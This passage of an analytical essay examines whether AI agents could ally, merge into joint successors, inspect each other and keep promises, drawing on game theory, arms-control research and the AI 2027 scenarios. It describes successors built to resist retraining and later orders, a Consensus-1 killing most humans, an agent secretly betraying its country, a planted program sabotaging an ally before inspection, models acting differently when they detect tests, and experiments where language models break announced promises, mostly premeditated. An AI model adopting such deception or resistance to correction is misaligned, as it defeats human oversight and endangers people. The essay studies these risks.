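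*wx* + (1 − *w*)(100 − *x*).

With *w* at 0.64, each unit adds 0.64 to the score if it goes to A's goal and 0.36 if it goes to B's. The successor therefore gives all 100 units to A's goal, and B would have done better to fight. With equal weights, every division scores 50, so the successor has no reason to prefer one over another.

The simplest remedy is to write the division itself into the successor's goal. The agents could also get the same result with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the successor maximises

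*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(100 − *x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm, the best choice is *x* = 100*w*, so a weight of 0.64 gives A's goal exactly 64 units. The original agents don't have to value computing power in this way themselves, as long as they agree to build a successor that does.

Agents whose goals can't be met by splitting resources need a lottery to merge. In a second message, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagines one agent that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Neither values a smaller share, so an even split would be worthless to both. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever target was slightly easier to reach. The agent with the harder target would foresee this and refuse to merge, but it would agree to let a fair coin toss decide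 which target the successor pursues.

Dai took this as a sign that standard decision theory is too narrow for agents that represent groups, because an agent that follows the theory never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The two agents can avoid the difficulty by tossing the coin themselves to decide which goal their successor will have.

In either case, they have to give up their weapons before they learn the result. Suppose A and B drew lots for the 100 units, with a 64% chance for A, but kept their armies. A would lose the draw 36% of the time and could then start the war, since fighting would still be worth 49 units to it. Once a successor holds both armies, the loser can no longer fight.

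### When the parties expect different things

Suppose A and B no longer agree on who would probably win. A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B thinks its own chance is 0.7. A then expects 56 units from war and B expects 49, a total of 105, so no division of 100 units satisfies both. In this example, a deal becomes impossible only when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 143%, so they can be quite overconfident and still reach one.

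Different beliefs are also a problem for the fixed weighted sum. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot carry it out, because it has no reason to care about the colour either.

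Critch and Russell prove that an efficient successor must instead shift weight toward the party whose predictions come true. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the successor has since observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob,

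which rescales to weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With those weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and cutting it in half scores 20, so she gets all of it. The arithmetic resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, except that it changes whose goal counts. It can also work quickly. After a second event to which Alice and Bob gave the same probabilities, Bob's weight would be close to 0.01.

The successor must also judge each party's gains by that party's own beliefs. Dai had earlier given an example of the problem with averaging the beliefs instead. Two agents find a safe and have one chance each to guess the combination. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and a try is worthwhile only if its expected value is above 2. Separately, both would try, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged agent with averaged beliefs would give each guess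 a 45% chance, value a try at 1.35 and leave the safe alone. Knowing this, the two agents would refuse to merge.

Critch wanted results like these to help rival nations share one powerful AI system rather than race to build their own. A built-in bet makes sharing more attractive because both sides expect to win it, but one of them will lose and may end up with almost no influence. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after they learn who won. Leeds's evidence on changed circumstances suggests that states might not be. An agent that has handed everything to a successor cannot change its mind, which makes a merger more reliable than a treaty but should also make an agent more cautious about agreeing to merge.

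### Consensus-1 and the handover

An agent that gave up its resources first would be at its partner's mercy, so both have to give them up at the same time. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, describes how they might do this. In both of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor called Consensus-1.

In the first ending, the two systems have developed goals that their makers never intended, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between those goals. The governments believe that it will care about the welfare of both countries. Consensus-1 has no rival left to restrain it, and it kills almost all humans in 2030.

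In the second ending, the American system, Safer-4, has the goals its makers wanted, but the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, does not and secretly offers to betray China. The two agree to divide the resources of outer space, with most going to the stronger American side. They design Consensus-1 to enforce this division despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. This version is closer to an arbitrator than to the successor Dai had in mind, because it keeps the two sides' shares separate instead of pursuing one combined goal.

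The handover relies on new chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips gradually, at the same pace and under inspection. If each side has 100 units of hardware and has replaced 30 of them, a side that breaks the deal has 70 units left and faces 130, because its own 30 new units join the other side's 100 in enforcing the treaty. Secret data centres also become less of a worry as the replacement goes on, since the new chips in each country would help to find them. The beginning is more dangerous because, with only 5 units replaced on each side, a side that broke the deal would have 95 units against 105, and a surprise attack could easily make up the difference.

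By the same arithmetic, an honest agent loses ground if its partner has sabotaged the design. Suppose Consensus-1 is secretly loyal to the partner. When each side has replaced 30 units, the victim has 70 and faces 130, and every further step makes its position worse. The scheme therefore works only if two agents can reliably check a successor while they build it, as Dai claims. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, another forum post, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that an agent cannot fully understand anything as powerful and complex as itself, whether a rival or its own successor.

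A later scenario from the same forecasting group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes the handover look harder. Three AI systems agree to divide space 50/25/25 and to build a Consensus-1 that will enforce the deal, but manufacturing enough of the special chips takes nearly a year, which would be too long for agents facing an imminent attack. While the chips are being made, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and the deal could collapse at any moment.

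Two of the three systems had formed a quicker partnership a few months earlier. They mixed hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout one company's operations, so that each depended on the other. The partnership held only because neither could seize power alone, so it was still an ordinary alliance, though an unusually integrated one. The scenario's author tried other endings before returning to Consensus-1, and was not sure whether this reflected a lack of imagination or a real feature of such conflicts. That uncertainty seems right, since the stories can help find weak points in the idea but are not evidence that it would work.

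Some agents may not want a successor at all. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI would threaten its original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. Two agents could respond by making their successor no smarter than themselves, although it would still control both agents' resources. An agent that values its own survival would also lose a great deal by shutting down once a faithful successor takes over, whereas one that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world would lose nothing.

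### Goals that nobody can read

Today's language models are neural networks with no explicit utility function that anyone could copy and average with another. Critics therefore argue that merging the goals of two such models is no more realistic than merging the values of two people.

Dai has given two answers. First, agents that repeatedly improve themselves may end up with explicit goals, because such goals would protect them from manipulation and gradual drift and make cooperation easier. Second, agents without explicit goals could still negotiate and build a successor whose values lie between theirs. The closest human equivalent Dai can think of is a couple raising children, but Dai expects the process to take AI agents far fewer resources and to work better.

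The second answer is more convincing because it assumes less about how future agents will work. But the agents would still need to know how to give a successor the values they had agreed on. According to *AI 2027*, developers can write down the principles they want a model to follow and train it on them, but cannot check whether the training worked. It treats a joint successor as impossible today, but predicts that building one will become easy once someone solves this problem for very capable systems. If that is right, the agents that most need to merge in the next few years may be unable to.

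### Bluffing for a larger share

In the example of the 100 units, A's share depends on its chance of winning a war that never takes place. If *p* is that chance, war is worth 70*p* to A, and half of what the merger saves adds 15, so A receives 70*p* + 15 units. If A can persuade B that *p* is 0.8 rather than 0.7, its share rises from 64 to 71. It would gain just as much by actually raising its chances, so it could spend up to 7 units' worth of its other property on weapons it never expected to use without losing overall. B has the same incentive, so the two could end up with their original shares after spending much of what the merger was supposed to save.

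Inspection would catch some bluffs, but it is risky for an agent with a secret weapon, because revealing the weapon gives its rival time to prepare a defence. The rival could address this by promising in advance to accept a smaller share if the weapon turned out to be real. Both agents would then need a trustworthy way to bind themselves before they merged, which raises the same problems as in the previous two sections.

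An agent can also lie about what it wants. Suppose B, which is due to receive 36 units, says it has no use for fewer than 50. A can expect only 49 from a war, so it would rather concede 50 than fight, and B gains 14 units by lying. If A could read B's goals, it would detect the lie. But B could rewrite its goals before the talks so that it really had no use for fewer than 50. An inspector would find nothing false, and B would still have gained 14 units by the standard of its old goals. A could refuse to recognise any goal B had adopted recently and insist on bargaining on the basis of an older copy of B's goals, but it would have to be sure the copy was genuine.

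Bluffing makes merging harder but not impossible. States also bluff about their strength and aims, and they still sign treaties. Unlike a state, however, an agent that has merged on the basis of a lie cannot renegotiate.

### Agents that humans can correct

Many AI safety researchers want humans to remain able to shut down an AI system or change how it works. Dai's 2019 post argues that this would seemingly prevent such a system, A, from merging with a system, B, that humans cannot correct. If A's makers could correct the merged system, B would be handing its resources to something they might later rewrite in their own favour. If they could not, they would lose control of everything A owned.

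Dai concluded that methods for making AI safe also need to preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, since systems that cannot do so will be less competitive. This is worrying for alliances because aggressors could merge as well as defenders. The agents most able to merge quickly may be those that no human controls, and an aggressor might well be among them.

Humans could instead become parties to the merger. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4 reports its secret negotiations accurately to the White House, which accepts the deal. The Americans' consent makes the merger legitimate from their side, and they keep what the treaty grants them. But they can no longer revise the treaty, because Consensus-1 puts it above later orders and retraining. Critch and Russell's theorem applies to parties that choose a plan for the machine at the start. They leave to future work the case in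 which the parties keep some control afterwards.

### Why states rarely merge

States occasionally unite by agreement. *Uniting States* (Parent, 2011) describes these unions as balancing coalitions of last resort and studies five cases: the United States, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway, Gran Colombia, and the European Union. Parent argues that leaders can join separate states into a lasting union only when they face a particularly serious threat. The number of states has continued to grow, even though trade and communication between countries are stronger than ever.

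According to Parent, whom Schwartz quotes in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, the threat must also be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". A mild or passing threat presumably does not justify giving up independence, an overwhelming one leaves no time to unite, and a state in less danger than its partner has less reason to join. On 16 June 1940, two days after German troops entered Paris, the British cabinet offered France a complete union with common citizenship and joint control of defence. French ministers rejected it the same day, some because they thought Britain would soon fall too. France asked for an armistice within hours.

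Schwartz thinks Parent's explanation gives too little weight to domestic politics, and cites the United Arab Republic as a case Parent left out. Egypt and Syria formed it in 1958, when Syrian leaders feared losing power to rivals at home. Egypt dominated the new state, and in 1961 Syrian officers seized Damascus and withdrew Syria from the union.

Many unions are also incomplete. Daniel Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* describes the United States between 1787 and 1861 as something between a set of independent states and a single hierarchy. Its members kept their own governments and militias, which helped eleven of them secede and fight a four-year war. The European Community was a looser union, in which France and West Germany kept separate armies. Rosato's *Europe United* argues that the two countries established it to balance against the Soviet Union and against each other.

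AI agents might avoid several of the obstacles that states face when they merge. A head of government who agrees to a union may lose office, and citizens may resent being governed from another country's capital. An agent that cares only about results in the world would have neither concern. But a weaker agent has as much reason as Syria had to fear that its partner will dominate the union, and more to lose if that happens. Norway could leave its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905, after ninety-one years, because it still had its own parliament and army. Agents that merged completely would have no separate institutions or forces that would let them leave.

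## The view that AI allies would be harder to trust than states

All of these arrangements depend on agents inspecting something, whether a program, a chip, a partner's goals or, before a merger, the successor they are building together. Sceptics doubt that inspection would show an agent what it most needs to know about an ally, and they think false assurance could do more harm than no assurance at all. Governments know that they are guessing about each other, but an agent that has inspected its partner may stop preparing for betrayal.

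The alliance example from the first section shows how this could happen. An ally there had to be more than 62.5% reliable. Suppose that 60% of possible partners are loyal. An agent that cannot tell them apart stays out. It then obtains a test that every loyal partner passes, and it believes that only one traitor in ten can pass as well. A partner that passes would be loyal with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94,

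so the agent joins. But if traitors have learned to pass every time, a pass carries no information, and the partner is still only 60% reliable. The agent would have done better without the test. Traitors also have a strong reason to learn, since other agents will trust whoever passes.

### Networks as hard to read as brains

Sceptics compare reading another agent's neural network to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. A scan shows a brain accurately, but nobody can use it to predict whether the patient will keep a promise next year. Similarly, a partner could have a complete copy of an agent's parameters and still be unable to predict what the agent would do in a war.

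Leskelä thinks AI agents could be worse at reading each other than humans are. Humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to living in groups, which makes them fairly good at showing and recognising honesty. Agents trained by different developers using different methods would lack these adaptations, and their minds might differ far more than any two human minds do.

This point is weaker for today's agents, which learn from much of the same human writing and have similar designs. Two versions of the same model would be even more alike, and Leskelä accepts that similar agents may find each other easier to understand. But similarity also helps a traitor, because an agent that knows how its partner's mind works has a good idea of which signs of betrayal its partner will look for.

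Leskelä doubts that building an agent from separate parts, each small enough to understand, would make the agent much easier to read. In a complex world, the parts of an effective agent probably have to work together so closely that the agent could use a trustworthy part for an untrustworthy purpose.

### Betrayals that inspectors would not find

Even if an agent's partner could read it completely, the agent might have prepared a betrayal somewhere else. Leskelä points out that it could secretly change its surroundings before opening itself to inspection. For example, it could leave an ordinary program on a rented server with instructions to cut off its ally's power supply in six months, then delete its own memory of doing so. The inspectors would correctly find that the agent was loyal and had no plan to betray anyone, even though the program was still set to run.

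Ruling this out would require searching everything the agent had ever interacted with. Leskelä thinks it is impossibly strict to demand that agents hide no relevant facts when making a commitment, because even tiny differences in what two agents know could matter.

Differences in ability make the problem worse. An agent that is more capable than its partner, or knows more about one subject, may be able to disguise its intentions without the partner noticing. Weak allies would suffer most. They already run the highest risk of both abandonment and entrapment, according to Peh and colleagues, and they would also be the least able to check a stronger partner. The stronger agent could probably read the weaker one quite well, so mutual inspection might leave the weaker agent more exposed and hardly better informed.

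An owner can also change an agent after the inspection by training it further, giving it new instructions or replacing its file. Attestation can show a partner that the program has changed, but the partner then has to inspect the new one. If an inspection takes a month and the owner updates the agent every week, the partner is always relying on a version it has not finished checking. The allies could agree to stop updating their agents, but they would fall behind an aggressor that kept improving its own.

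### Showing good faith without showing where to strike

Research on arms control suggests that inspection, besides leaving these gaps, often does harm, which may make the gaps harder for allies to accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states spend enormous sums on weapons when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that states can remove this fear by giving inspectors enough access, but refuse to because inspectors checking a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

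A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The inspections must be thorough enough to deter the inspected side from cheating, but must not tell the other side so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose that A inspects B, and let *t* be the probability that A catches B if B cheats. The deal is worth 6 to each side. Cheating is worth 10 to B if it succeeds and 2 if A catches it, so B keeps the deal if

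6 ≥ 10(1 − *t*) + 2*t*,

which means that *t* must be at least 0.5. The more B opens up, the more A learns about B's weaknesses. If attacking B is worth 3 + 4*t* to A, A keeps the deal as long as *t* is no higher than 0.75. Any level of inspection from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore works. But if the inspections give away twice as much, an attack is worth 3 + 8*t*, and A keeps the deal only up to 0.375. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides.

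In Coe and Vaynman's more elaborate model, the two sides could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. In the example, even if successful cheating were worth 100 to B, a 96% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Such inspections could therefore bind an agent that stands to win everything by betrayal, which no deposit can do. This assumes that A can respond in time to deny B most of the gain.

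Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how much damage the trade-off can do. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Refusing inspection is thus poor evidence of guilt, since a loyal AI agent might also turn inspectors away to protect its vulnerabilities.

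The same problem undermined attempts to limit conventional weapons between the world wars. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have exposed gaps in its forces. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each navy could count with the help of spies.

During the Cold War, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, this "Open Skies" plan would have given the Americans a great deal of intelligence at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was. The Soviet government turned it down. Most of the arms agreements the two sides reached covered weapons that each could monitor without the other's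 help.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be severe when inspectors have to look closely and when what they are inspecting is close to other secrets. Both conditions seem to apply to AI agents. An agent's loyalty, its skills, the worst offer it would accept and the tricks that would fool it are all stored in the same parameters. A partner with a copy could run the agent privately and rehearse a negotiation or an attack as often as it liked.

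This would raise the reliability that an agent should demand of its allies. In the first section's example, joining was worthwhile if 8*p* was greater than 5, because an agent whose ally deserted it got 0. If the ally had also learned its weaknesses and passed them to the aggressor, it might get −5 instead. The condition for joining becomes

8*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 5,

or *p* greater than about 0.77. An inspection that raised the agent's confidence in its ally from 60% to 75% would have been enough to justify joining at the old threshold, but it falls short of the new one.

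Inspecting for loyalty is also harder than inspecting for weapons. Coe and Vaynman's argument relies on weapons being easy to observe once inspectors have access. They contrast weapons with resolve, a state's willingness to fight, which is inherently hard to observe. An ally's loyalty is much closer to resolve, because an agent inspecting its ally has to predict what the ally will do in circumstances that have never occurred, rather than find out whether a factory exists.

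Vaynman's more recent book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political uncertainty in a rival country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make an arms agreement possible, according to New Books Network's summary. So frequent updates to AI agents would not necessarily stop their owners from making deals. But countries change leaders only occasionally, and a deal with an agent that changed every week would have to survive the equivalent of a new leader every week.

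### Disclosure with conditions attached

The agent in the previous section could not reveal its secret weapon because its rival would use the warning to prepare a defence. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) suggest in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that agents could avoid this problem if they can read each other's programs. An agent would reveal its secret only to a program already committed to using the information as agreed.

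They illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war over some territory. The following numbers are invented, but the structure is theirs. The territory is worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. B has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. A cannot tell which it faces, but thinks that B is weak with probability 0.8. If A offers 60, B accepts either way and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which gives A an average of

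0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68.

A therefore offers 20, and if B is strong, they go to war.

A strong B would like to prove its strength, because A would then offer it 60 and keep 40, which is better than the 20 that A could expect from a war. But inspectors who assess B's army will also find a weak point in its defences. If a surprise attack there would take 15 from B, letting the inspectors in would leave B with 45, so B keeps them out and fights, expecting 60. Showing the army while hiding the weak point would solve the problem, but inspectors often cannot learn about one without learning about the other.

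With conditional disclosure, B's program first reads A's. It reveals B's defences only if A's program will respond by giving B, say, 70 and not attacking the weak point. Each then gets 10 more than it would from war. A verbal promise from A to do the same would not be credible, because A would gain by attacking once it knew the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it, including every such outcome that wastes nothing. This result is a version of Tennenholtz's folk theorem for players with secrets, and the players have the same difficulty agreeing on one outcome among many.

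They also designed a program that would do this without requiring an exact match between the players' texts. It extends Oesterheld's simulator, so with a small probability ε it discloses and cooperates without waiting to see how the others behave. Someone can exploit this, but only a little. If *u* is the highest payoff in the game, the most a player can gain by submitting a different program is

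*u*[1/(1 − ε)² − 1],

which is about 2% of *u* when ε is 0.01 and 11% when ε is 0.05.

The design depends on neither program knowing, when one simulates the other, whether it is in the simulation or the real game. A program that could tell might cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. This precaution also matters for the debate about testing AI agents.

To use conditional disclosure in practice, each agent would have to prove that the code it shows governs what it does. It would also have to stop its partner from finding its secrets in that code before the disclosure conditions take effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating an agent's strategy from its private information, so that it could show only the strategy. Alternatively, both agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other in full and report only what the agreement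 allowed, and the box would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out anything else.

The box handles the trade-off between transparency and security better than anything states have, because a copy never leaves it with what it learned, while an arms inspector remembers any weak point he saw. But the box doesn't help if the copies can't understand each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that agents trained separately may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. They add that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the abilities their theorem requires.

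### What inspectors could establish in 2026

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes change what a model does by strengthening or suppressing them. But they cannot produce a reliable list of a model's goals. Leskelä notes that even a good explanation of an agent's past decisions would not necessarily let a partner predict its choice in a particular negotiation, especially if the agent was trying to mislead.

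In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks people began discussing verification and auditing too early. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's aims match those its developers intended), but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on the tests. An agent inspecting a potential ally would have the same difficulty. Passing a test required by a treaty would be useful evidence only if the test measured loyalty.

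The most detailed outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers. METR thought the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations did not make obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities.

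A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were still not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

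Limited ability is a poor basis for an alliance, because an agent facing an aggressor needs capable allies, and the more capable they are, the less it can rely on their weakness to keep it safe from them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe hidden misalignment across all situations. It bases this judgment on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Much of the argument therefore depends on how Anthropic made the models rather than on what it found inside them. A potential ally could make a similar argument only if it knew an agent's training history, which is among a developer's most closely guarded secrets.

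METR encountered this problem in November 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in a commercial setting, and the solution was to let a trusted inspector see more than it could publish.

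Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all such evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test than when they did not. Anthropic reported the same year that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. Other experiments have shown that models can have behaviours that ordinary testing does not reveal.

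These findings support the sceptics, but they do not show that AI allies are less reliable than states. Jurkovic and colleagues were asking whether Anthropic could confidently rule out a catastrophe, while a state deciding whether to join an ally needs much less certainty. States keep about two-thirds of their alliance promises when war puts them to the test, and a reviewer's best guess that a model is safe may well be more reliable than that. However, this comparison is too favourable to AI agents, because Anthropic wanted its models to be well behaved and had reason to look for problems, whereas the owner of a treacherous agent would want it to pass the review.

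### Testing copies, and agents built to be read

Defenders of inspection reply that an agent does not need to understand its partner if it can test how the partner behaves. It could run a thousand copies of the partner through simulated wars, while a government has only one chance to find out whether its ally will fight.

How much testing helps depends on how well the partner can recognise a test. Suppose a partner will betray its ally whenever it believes the opportunity is real. If it mistakes one test in 100 for a real opportunity, a thousand tests will almost certainly catch it, since the chance of missing it is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. If it mistakes only one in 100,000, the chance of catching it falls to about 1%. Making tests more realistic is therefore more useful than running more of them.

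Doubt about whether an occasion is real can also restrain a traitor that no test has caught. Suppose that a successful betrayal would gain it 20, and that betraying its ally in a test would expose it and cost it 5. If *r* is the probability it gives to the occasion being real, it gains by betrayal only if

20*r* > 5(1 − *r*),

or *r* is greater than 0.2. An ally that regularly stages convincing opportunities for betrayal could keep *r* below that level. This is a real advantage over states, which cannot secretly rehearse a war with each other's governments.

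The advantage of being able to test an AI ally is probably smallest when the alliance matters most. A small opportunity to cheat is easy to stage, but a simulated invasion would have to include the aggressor, the other allies and many consistent details about the world. A capable agent could look for evidence that would be too difficult to fake. The partner also needs a copy of the agent to test, which raises the security problem again unless the tests take place in something like DiGiovanni and Clifton's box.

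A more ambitious reply is that agents will redesign themselves to be readable, which Leskelä thinks is possible. Superhuman agents might understand the foundations of intelligence well enough to replace their complicated networks with more compact designs, and they would have a reason to if others preferred partners they could read. She describes a pattern in which early AI systems are better than humans at most things but poor at making believable commitments, and their successors are very good at making them.

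It is uncertain how much efficiency an agent would lose by being readable. Some interpretability researchers argue that the loss need not be large, at least for models that make predictions from a fixed set of data. Many different models can often do such a task about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this extends to competing general agents, where a small loss of efficiency could matter. She also notes that a compact design is not necessarily readable.

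Redesign would not solve the problem of surroundings either, because an agent could arrange its betrayal before making itself transparent. The early period may also be the dangerous one, because if an expansionist agent attacks before its rivals have redesigned themselves, they will have to decide whom to trust while they are still opaque to one another.

An agent could avoid a full redesign by training a simpler delegate for a single negotiation and letting its partner watch the training. But Leskelä points out that somebody must still carry out what the delegate agrees to, and in a war this would presumably take an agent as capable and opaque as the original.

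### What states can see of each other

States are not transparent either. In August 1939, British and French officers were in Moscow to negotiate an alliance against Germany when the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman note that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its programmes so well in the past that a lack of direct evidence seemed normal.

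Governments find it hard to hide preparations for a large military operation. They need ships, barracks and fuel, which satellites can photograph, and they usually need months. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be much easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian equipment. An AI agent's preparations would mostly be hard to observe, as cyber weapons are. A satellite image can show a data centre and its rough size, but not whether its programs are forecasting the weather or planning an attack on an ally.

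Governments also consist of many people, some of whom reveal secrets. The world learned about much of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Spies recruit officials with grievances, and in open political systems journalists and legislators argue about foreign commitments in public. For instance, the American law on troop numbers in Europe shows allies that Congress would resist a sudden withdrawal. An AI agent could plan a betrayal without telling anyone, and its copies would be less likely than a cabinet minister to have second thoughts. As long as humans own and run the agents, their employees can still leak plans, but that source of warning would weaken as agents took over more of the work.

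A free press also makes inspections less dangerous. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state with an open society gives up little by admitting inspectors, because outsiders already know most of what they would find. The closest equivalent among AI agents is one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. Such an agent has few secrets left, so letting an ally inspect it adds little risk. But the aggressor can download it too, and has as much time as the ally to look for its weaknesses.

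## Whether AI agents keep their promises to each other today

Agents would have less need to inspect each other if they usually kept their promises. Researchers have tested whether they do in games where language models can make promises that nothing enforces. The models break a large share of these promises, but the share varies too much between games for one figure to describe how reliable a model is.

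### Saying one thing and planning another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of a game together. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would tell the others.
2. The agents took turns to announce their moves publicly, and each could see the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its actual move.

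The announcements were not binding. After each round, the agents learned what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when they wrote their next plans.

An agent broke its announcement if it then made a different move. The table shows how often this happened when all five agents in a group were copies of the same model. Each percentage is based on 1,000 announcements.

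| Game | What each player chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, when everyone splits the bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Whether to visit a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
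| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to do a chore that only one player needs to do | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a fund that everyone shares | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | How hard to work, when the laziest player sets the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The rates range from 0% to 98.6%, and each model's rate varies by at least 60 percentage points. Llama was the most honest of the three models in the tragedy of the commons and the least honest in the other five games.

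The weakest-link game most resembles the first section's alliance example, in which only doubt stops two willing states from forming an alliance. Each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. If everyone chooses the maximum effort of 5, each earns 15 − 10 = 5. A player that lowers its effort by one unit from there saves 2 but loses 3, so it has no reason to cheat. The Claude agents followed every announcement they made in this game and always earned the full 5. The GPT-5.2 agents followed about 85% of theirs but earned only 0.6 on average, so honesty alone did not lead them to choose high effort together.

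The diner's dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma in which five players split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only a fifth of the increase, or 1.2. Each diner therefore does better by ordering the expensive dish, although each would earn 3 if all five ordered the cheap one and only 2 if all five ordered the expensive one.

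Across all eighteen combinations of model and game, about four in five breaches were premeditated, meaning that the agent's private plan was already to announce one move and make another. Almost all breaches were premeditated in the three conditions with the most broken announcements (GPT-5.2 in the diner's dilemma, and Llama in the diner's dilemma and El Farol). The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where only 4.5% of breaches were planned and the rest were changes of mind.

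This is less sinister than it sounds, because the instructions required each agent to state its plan separately from its public message. A model could easily take that as a hint that the two might differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move.

By contrast, models in their companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), played each game only once and broke promises in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make. Whether a breach looks planned or careless seems to depend partly on how the experimenters set up the promise.

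### Breaches that were not betrayals

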